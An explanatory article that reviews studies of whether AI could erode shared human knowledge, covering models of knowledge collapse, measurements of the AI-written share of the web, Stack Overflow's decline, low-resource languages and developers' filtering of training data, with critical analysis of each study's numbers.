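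Unlike AI models in training, people can choose what to learn from. In Peterson's model, people earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so rare ideas become more valuable once everyone neglects them. People who notice this will pay to sample from the full range of ideas.

Peterson finds that public knowledge ends up further from the truth when AI is cheaper. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), the distance after nine generations was 0.09 when the AI was no cheaper than the alternative, 0.22 when it cost 20% less, and 0.40 when it cost half as much. The distance was smaller when people learned faster which kind of sample was more useful.

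In Peterson's model, public knowledge keeps getting worse only when new generations are added. Without them, people lose some of the tails of the knowledge curve once, and then the loss stops. Each new generation assumes that existing public knowledge is all there is, and the AI cuts the tails off that narrower curve. If knowledge followed a normal curve and everyone used only the AI, each generation would inherit about 42% of the previous one's spread, leaving about 7% of the original spread after three generations.

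All of these numbers are assumptions, and Peterson says the curve is a metaphor. The result depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. When Peterson let it cover two standard deviations on either side of the mean, its effect was minimal. So it matters how much real models leave out, and whether they are leaving out more over time.

### The study behind the "vicious cycle"

Cawley reported on TechRadar that a "vicious cycle" could cause a global collapse of knowledge (*AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity*, October 2, 2026). This and similar news reports drew on *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), which measures how many different claims language models make about a topic but doesn't measure such a cycle.

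The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, wording each request in 200 ways. They used software to divide the answers into 70 million claims and group together those that meant the same thing. If p is the share of all claims that falls into a given group, diversity is

exp(−Σ p ln p),

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. This gives the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. Four equally common claims score 4, but if one of them makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the score is only about 2.6.

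GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621 for variety on average. The top 40 pages from a Google search scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) states that GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied than Google, but these scores make it about 15.7% less varied. The true gap could be larger, because the method tends to underestimate the variety of the search results.

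Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones in every model family except Qwen. Claims were also more varied when models could use search results, but larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. For five of the eight countries studied, the models' claims about local topics reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language Wikipedia.

In B.T.'s *Ensidig brug af chatbots kan resultere i videnskollaps* (2026), Isabelle Augenstein, one of the researchers, fears that models will in future learn from their own output, which is already less varied than human writing. Wright and colleagues likewise warn that search results would lose their advantage if AI text came to dominate them. But they didn't retrain any models on their own output or test what users know. They found that variety has grown, which is evidence against a steady decline so far.

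The comparison with Google has limits too. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic or asks a chatbot the same thing in 200 ways. The measure also counts false claims, so some of the web's extra variety may be mistakes. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by considering only valid answers. They found that leading models often give the same few standard answers to questions that have many good ones.

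### When good advice discourages learning

AI could harm shared knowledge even if its advice is accurate and varied. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts from the idea that people produce two kinds of knowledge when they work something out. A programmer who tracks down a bug learns how to fix her own system, and may also learn something that helps other programmers. She does this to fix her own system, so if AI can fix it for her, she has less reason to investigate the bug, and other programmers lose what she would have learned.

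In the model, X measures how accurately a community knows the facts that everyone needs. E is the general knowledge that people's efforts add in each period, and s measures how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge less accurate. The next period's stock, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + s.

Suppose s is 0.1, so the stock of shared knowledge can never exceed 10. If people add 5 in each period, the stock stays at 5. If AI advice halves what they add, the stock settles at about 3.9, a drop of only about 22%.

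Collapse requires a second step. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that advice about someone's own situation is useless without general knowledge, just as a list of symptoms is little use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. As general knowledge shrinks, people get less out of working on their own problems, so they make less effort, and general knowledge shrinks further.

Even then, knowledge falls to zero only if people respond very strongly to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that effort e lowers a person's payoff by e^α/α, and show that a community's knowledge can get stuck near zero only if α is below 1.25. With α at exactly 1.25, halving the reward for a small effort would cut that effort to a sixteenth, and a lower α would make the cut even larger. Such a community can get stuck even without AI, but better AI advice makes this easier, and once the advice is accurate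 enough, knowledge inevitably collapses.

The theory doesn't establish whether real people respond this strongly. Acemoglu and colleagues do cite evidence for the first step, including lower activity on the programming site Stack Overflow after ChatGPT appeared. This suggests that AI can replace some public exchange of knowledge, but not that the rest will disappear. They propose making AI advice deliberately less accurate so that people keep learning. That would give people worse advice now to prevent a collapse that may not happen.

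Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same. Real communities include people, whom Robbins compares to grandmothers who help raise the young, whose main work is to maintain and pass on general knowledge. They don't do this work to solve their own problems, so AI advice needn't discourage them. If they add even a little in every period, knowledge can't fall to zero.

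This is a strong objection to the prediction of complete collapse, but knowledge could still fall a long way. In the example above, if specialists add 0.1 each period and nobody else adds anything, the stock settles at about 0.95, less than a tenth of the maximum of 10. Robbins's argument also assumes that communities will keep paying for teachers, editors and senior practitioners when cheap advice is available.

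### When people and AI learn from each other

Neither model explains how people might become surer of something false. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility. It defines lock-in as a whole population becoming confident in false beliefs and attached to them because people and AI learn from each other. In the paper's mathematical model, this requires a feedback loop and too much trust.

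Suppose a user has seen evidence that puts the odds at 2 to 1 in favor of a claim that is actually false. The user mentions the claim to a chatbot that learns from its users, and the chatbot later repeats it. If the user treats the repetition as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 4 to 1. After five such exchanges, they reach 64 to 1, although nobody has checked the claim again. Repeated citations gave the beta-amyloid claim authority in a similar way.

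In the researchers' simulations, diversity fell before beliefs locked in, so a drop in diversity could serve as an early warning. They looked for such a drop in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that the range of concepts narrowed around the release of some new versions. They say this partially supports the hypothesis. The cause of the narrowing is uncertain, because a new version can also attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks. The narrowing also doesn't show that anyone became more confident of something false.

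A feedback loop between people and AI need not do harm. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an AI system that combines what people know. In the model, some ways of training the system reliably improve learning if it updates slowly enough, but none do if it updates too fast. Systems trained on local or specialized data also improve learning in every setting they consider, while replacing those systems with a single global one leaves people worse informed about at least one thing.

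### Can imitation wear out a style?

In March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator that could redraw photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, and social media filled with the results. The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel argued in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse* that such imitation harms the original films. He compared the effect to semantic satiation, in which a word repeated many times starts to sound meaningless. He argued that the imitations don't have to be perfect if there are enough of them. Hoel had enjoyed turning a photograph of his children into a Ghibli picture, but by the third picture he felt sad. He expected to feel more distant from *My Neighbor Totoro* the next time his family watched it.

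Hoel thinks the flood of pictures has changed what *Totoro* means to its audience. The film is as good as it was in 1988, so measuring the works themselves would not reveal this kind of decline.

His evidence is his own reaction and similar comments from other people. The comparison with semantic satiation is imperfect, because a repeated word normally regains its meaning soon after the repetition stops. If styles behave the same way, the damage would last only as long as people kept seeing the imitations. A reader of the essay offered a more hopeful comparison with the spread of fast food across Europe, which eventually made some people want traditional cooking again and left both available.

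AI also arguably lets more people make things from their own experience. A parent who can't draw can now make a picture of an afternoon with the children, a subject no earlier film contained. Miyazaki complained that animators didn't look at real people, but these pictures at least began with them. Doshi and Hauser found that less creative writers gained the most from GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that AI can also help people who would otherwise struggle to express themselves. But those writers weren't necessarily telling stories from their own lives.

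The Ghibli pictures combined new subjects with a borrowed style, so they may have meant a lot to the families in them and little to strangers. If so, Hoel and his critics could both be right about different audiences. Researchers could test Hoel's claim by showing one group of people hundreds of Ghibli imitations and another group the original photographs, then having both watch *Totoro*. If the first group enjoyed it less, they could repeat the test with new participants who wait a month before watching the film, to see whether the effect wears off.

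## The web since ChatGPT

Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, so writing that people publish there with the help of AI can end up in the training data of later models. How much these models train on the output of earlier ones depends partly on how much of the web AI has written. Estimates of that share from three 2026 studies fall between a tenth and a third.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, used English-language pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly saves copies of public webpages. It ran them through Open Pangram, a free program from the company Pangram that looks for the habits of AI writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and program but included every language. *The Impact of AI-Generated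 Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) ran newly published English-language sites from the Internet Archive through Pangram's commercial detector. All three studies counted text that AI had edited as well as text it had written.

| Study | What it counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
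| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |

### Why the figures differ

A snapshot of the web includes many pages older than ChatGPT, so AI text makes up a smaller share of the whole web than of its newest pages. This would make the two Pew figures consistent. If 35% of newer pages contain AI text and the detector wrongly flags 1% of older ones, an overall figure of 10% implies that about a quarter of all pages are newer.

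The two 35% figures aren't directly comparable. Dolezal and colleagues counted sites that were new in 2025, while Pew's figure covers pages published since late 2022. According to Pew's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. Pew's 35% therefore comes from fewer than 1,500 pages, which the methodology says aren't a random selection. News articles, for instance, may be far more likely to carry a date than a plumber's home page.

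The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain, and it is wider for English alone. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 33% of English-only pages and 17% of pages with no English. Their English estimate is more than three times Pew's, though it comes from the same archive a month later.

One reason is that Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens, which removed about 42% of all captures. Pew's methodology doesn't mention such a cutoff. Visokay and colleagues also corrected for AI text that the detector misses. If all of Pew's flagged pages were among the 58% with enough text, leaving out the rest would raise Pew's 10% to about 17%, and correcting for a detector that catches 72% of AI text would raise it to about 24%, still short of 33%. The two teams also set the detector differently. It flagged about 1% of pages from before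 ChatGPT in Pew's study, but 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in Visokay and colleagues' study. Running both procedures on the same pages would show how much each choice matters.

### What detectors get wrong

A detector makes two kinds of error. It flags some human writing, and it misses some AI writing. If it flags a share f of all pages, including a share a of the human ones and a share s of the AI ones, the true share of AI pages is

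(f − a) / (s − a).

For example, if it flags 20% of pages, with a at 4.5% and s at 72%, the true share is about 23%.

False alarms matter most when AI text is rare. He, Govindan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeGenTWeb* that if 5% of sites are AI-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, about a sixth of the sites it flags are not AI-written. If 25% of sites were AI-written, the same detector would be wrong about only 3% of the sites it flags. One of the false alarms in their tests was a site that hosts the Bible. The Bible appears so often in training data that its wording is very predictable to language models, and this kind of detector treats predictable wording as a sign of AI text.

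Now that AI text is common, the detector's misses distort the totals more than its false alarms do. Visokay and colleagues could measure false alarms well, because almost anything the detector flags on pages from before 2022 must be a mistake. To measure misses, they had to rely on collections of known AI text, much of it from older models. The detector caught only 36% of the non-English text in those collections. If it catches half of the AI text on real pages, the estimate for non-English pages falls from 17% to about 12%.

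All three studies also rely on detectors from Pangram, so their agreement on the upward trend is less independent than it looks. A study by He and colleagues is a better check because it used an unrelated detector and judged each site as a whole, based on 15 of its pages. Among English-language sites with enough prose to judge, the share written mostly by AI rose from 2% in late 2022 to 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. They consider this a lower bound because their detector misses much of the text from the newest models.

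### Where the AI text is

AI text is least common on the sites that others link to most. Visokay and colleagues ranked web domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains linking to them. In the top group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages had AI text. In the bottom group, which consists of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, 27.5% did. The difference remained when the researchers compared pages of similar length, language and domain type. About 6% of pages on .gov and .edu sites had AI text, compared with 29.5% on .com sites.

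People who search for advice still come across a lot of AI-written text. Researchers entered 10,000 how-to questions into Bing in 2025. For about two thirds of the questions, the top 20 results included at least one site written mostly by AI.

The spread also seems to be speeding up. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. But they also cite a count by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of *new* English articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. If the AI share of all new pages were level, and new pages replaced old ones at a steady rate, the overall share would rise more and more slowly. So articles may differ from the rest of the web, or people may be using AI to rewrite existing pages.

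None of these counts measures how much the web feeds on itself. If a hotel owner describes her renovated rooms and has a chatbot polish the text, the detectors would flag her page even though it contains new information. They would pass a page that someone wrote without AI, even if it only summarized five other travel sites.

### Is the writing getting worse?

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common complaints about AI text. They divided their sites into 33 monthly samples from 2022 to 2025 and checked whether each problem grew as the share of AI text rose.

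Two of the six complaints held up. In months with more AI text, the sites were more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). AI pages were also 33% more similar to each other than human pages were, but both groups had low similarity because two random webpages rarely have much in common. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average was 0.070 for two AI pages and 0.053 for two human ones. If AI pages make up 35% of new sites, and the similarity between an AI page and a human page falls midway between those values, the average for all new sites rises only to about 0.059.

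AI may not have caused even this increase. The share of AI text grew throughout the period, so anything else that changed steadily over those years would correlate with it. He and colleagues also found that sites written mostly by AI are more likely than others to sell something, and sales pages probably already resembled each other and sounded cheerful before ChatGPT. Comparing pages from the same kind of business, written with and without AI, would help separate the effect of AI from that of the type of site.

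Dolezal and colleagues found no significant fall in factual accuracy or variety of style, and no significant change in how often pages link to other sources or how repetitive each text is. But with 33 samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant. The correlation for similarity of style was 0.24, in the direction critics predicted. It's also unclear what this correlation measures, because the paper describes the style test in two ways.

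The accuracy test was small. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, so it covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. It could easily have missed a modest rise in errors. The accuracy of the web may have held up, but this test is weak evidence that it did.

Some habits of style have spread. In Pew's samples of pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as common in 2026 as in early 2023, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" were nearly three times as common. In one description of their test, Dolezal and colleagues say it compares three-letter sequences. Such a test might barely detect these changes.

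### Fewer questions in public

The loop also becomes more closed if people publish less of what they know. One example is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Using the site's public database, PPC Land (2026) counted 1.34 million new questions in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports that the site received about 1,000 questions a month by September 2026, down from about 207,000 in March 2014.

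The decline began before ChatGPT. Questions on Stack Overflow fell about 8% a year, from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, and users had long complained of hostile moderation. If that rate had continued, the site would still have received about a million questions in 2025, almost ten times the actual number. AI is the obvious explanation for most of the difference. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

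Other sites haven't necessarily followed. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

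Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as those in earlier studies, because online communities are always growing and shrinking at different rates. They therefore doubt early estimates such as a 25% fall in Stack Overflow's activity within six months. This is a good reason to distrust the 25% figure, but ordinary fluctuations can't plausibly explain the site's loss of more than 90% of its activity in three years. Programmers may have switched to chatbots before other people did because they can run a chatbot's answer and see immediately whether it works.

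In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied which questions disappeared from Stack Overflow. They had an AI model grade a sample by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The share of questions on rare topics also grew relative to common ones, so the remaining questions became more varied in subject.

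Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes. But their percentages are shares of a collapsing total, and programmers were publishing far fewer advanced questions too. If 15% of the questions in 2022 were advanced, there were about 200,000 of them. Even if 54% were advanced throughout 2025, there were only about 59,000.

Losing the easy questions may do little harm, since the site already has about 24 million questions and many new ones would have repeated them. Losing hard questions about new software is worse because the archive doesn't contain the answers. Programmers still publish documentation and code, and an AI agent can test its own code by running it. But when someone works out an undocumented fix in a private chat with an AI, other people can't find it, though the AI company may be able to learn from it.

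It is less clear whether the experts are leaving. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors, in which highly rated users withdrew at an increasing rate. But *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which newcomers accounted for most of the decline and experienced users stayed active. On a smaller sister site for programmers who use Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, the experts had left before ChatGPT arrived. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that top-rated users wrote 53.5% of accepted answers there in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022.

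Those who stay may also be using AI. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers soon after ChatGPT's release, but *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) found that words typical of AI became more common in answers on the wider network of sites. Part of the rise came from people who had posted regularly before ChatGPT, so a long-standing account doesn't guarantee that its owner wrote an answer without AI.

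### Languages with little text online

In languages with few speakers online, machine-made text was a problem before ChatGPT. Brian Thompson and four colleagues reported in 2024 that machine translations make up a large part of the web text in such languages. They inferred this from the poor quality of sentences that appear on the web in many languages. A model that learns one of these languages from the web may therefore learn it largely from the flawed output of older translation programs.

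Rare words are also more likely to disappear in smaller languages. A word that appears once in every 100,000 words occurs 10,000 times in a billion words of English, but only ten times in a million words of a smaller language. In a closed loop, the formula from Suresh and colleagues gives the smaller language's word an 18% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while the English word is almost certain to survive. Real training isn't a closed loop, but the word is still much easier to lose in the smaller language.

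*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that these languages are also the hardest to repair. Collecting and checking new human text is expensive, and communities that can't afford it may turn to synthetic text, which adds to the problem. Filters can make things worse if they treat unusual but authentic language as errors. A filter could remove a dialect spelling or a sentence that mixes two languages but keep a fluent translation.

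Their paper makes an argument but offers no measurements, and the prevalence studies can't supply them. More than half of the non-English pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample are in languages for which they had no test texts. They could therefore estimate an average for languages other than English, but not how much AI text there is in Xhosa or Quechua. Native speakers could read a random sample of pages in a few such languages and judge how many were machine-generated.

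### What developers do about it

AI developers can filter web text, use older text, license data or pay people to write new text. Leading companies publish few details about how they filter, so outsiders mostly have to study public text collections.

Filters for training data let some obvious nonsense through. Some website owners set traps that feed endless pages of it to the programs that collect the data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes one such page in FineWeb, a public collection built from Common Crawl. In one sentence on the page, the Red Sox and the Dutch "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", yet a language filter had classed the page as English with 98.5% confidence. When the researchers reproduced FineWeb's filtering, it kept only 3% of the trap pages they tested, but fluent AI text should be much harder to remove.

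Some filters may even favor AI text. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, describes a quality filter trained with AI-written instructions and popular Reddit explanations as its examples of good writing. Such a filter might score a chatbot's tidy answer higher than a person's rambling but original one.

Filtering by date is a more reliable way to exclude recent AI text. Common Crawl has saved pages since 2008, and a page saved before November 2022 can't contain anything from ChatGPT, though it also can't cover later events. Developers can keep training on the human text in this archive, whereas the most alarming experiments on model collapse assume that AI text replaces human text.

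Licensing gives AI developers access to sites where people still write. In 2024, OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow, and Google made one with Reddit. According to PPC Land, licensing earned Reddit $36 million in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. But a license doesn't ensure that people will keep writing new material. Stack Overflow now sells access to "decades of verified, technical knowledge", most of which dates from before the site's decline. In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a company executive responds to predictions of the site's death by saying that people are merely getting the same knowledge in a different way. That fairly describes the archive, but it doesn't explain who will write about new software.

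Developers also pay people to write and rate answers. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had hired about 40 contractors to do this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to have little effect on the later stages of training, which mostly use newly made data. Any damage should therefore appear first in what a model learns from the web, such as rare facts and unusual ways of writing.

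None of these studies reports a deployed model that got worse because of AI text in its web data. Dolezal and colleagues argue that their 35% figure makes model collapse a practical concern rather than just a theoretical risk, but they didn't train a model to test this. Better methods and more computing power could also hide any damage from outsiders.

Researchers could test whether AI text does hidden damage to models by training two of the same size on equal amounts of text from a 2026 snapshot of the web. They would remove pages that detectors flag as AI-written from the first model's data, and human-written pages of similar length and subject from the second's. If the first model did better on recent human writing, especially on rare words and facts, the AI text left in the second model's data would be the likely cause.
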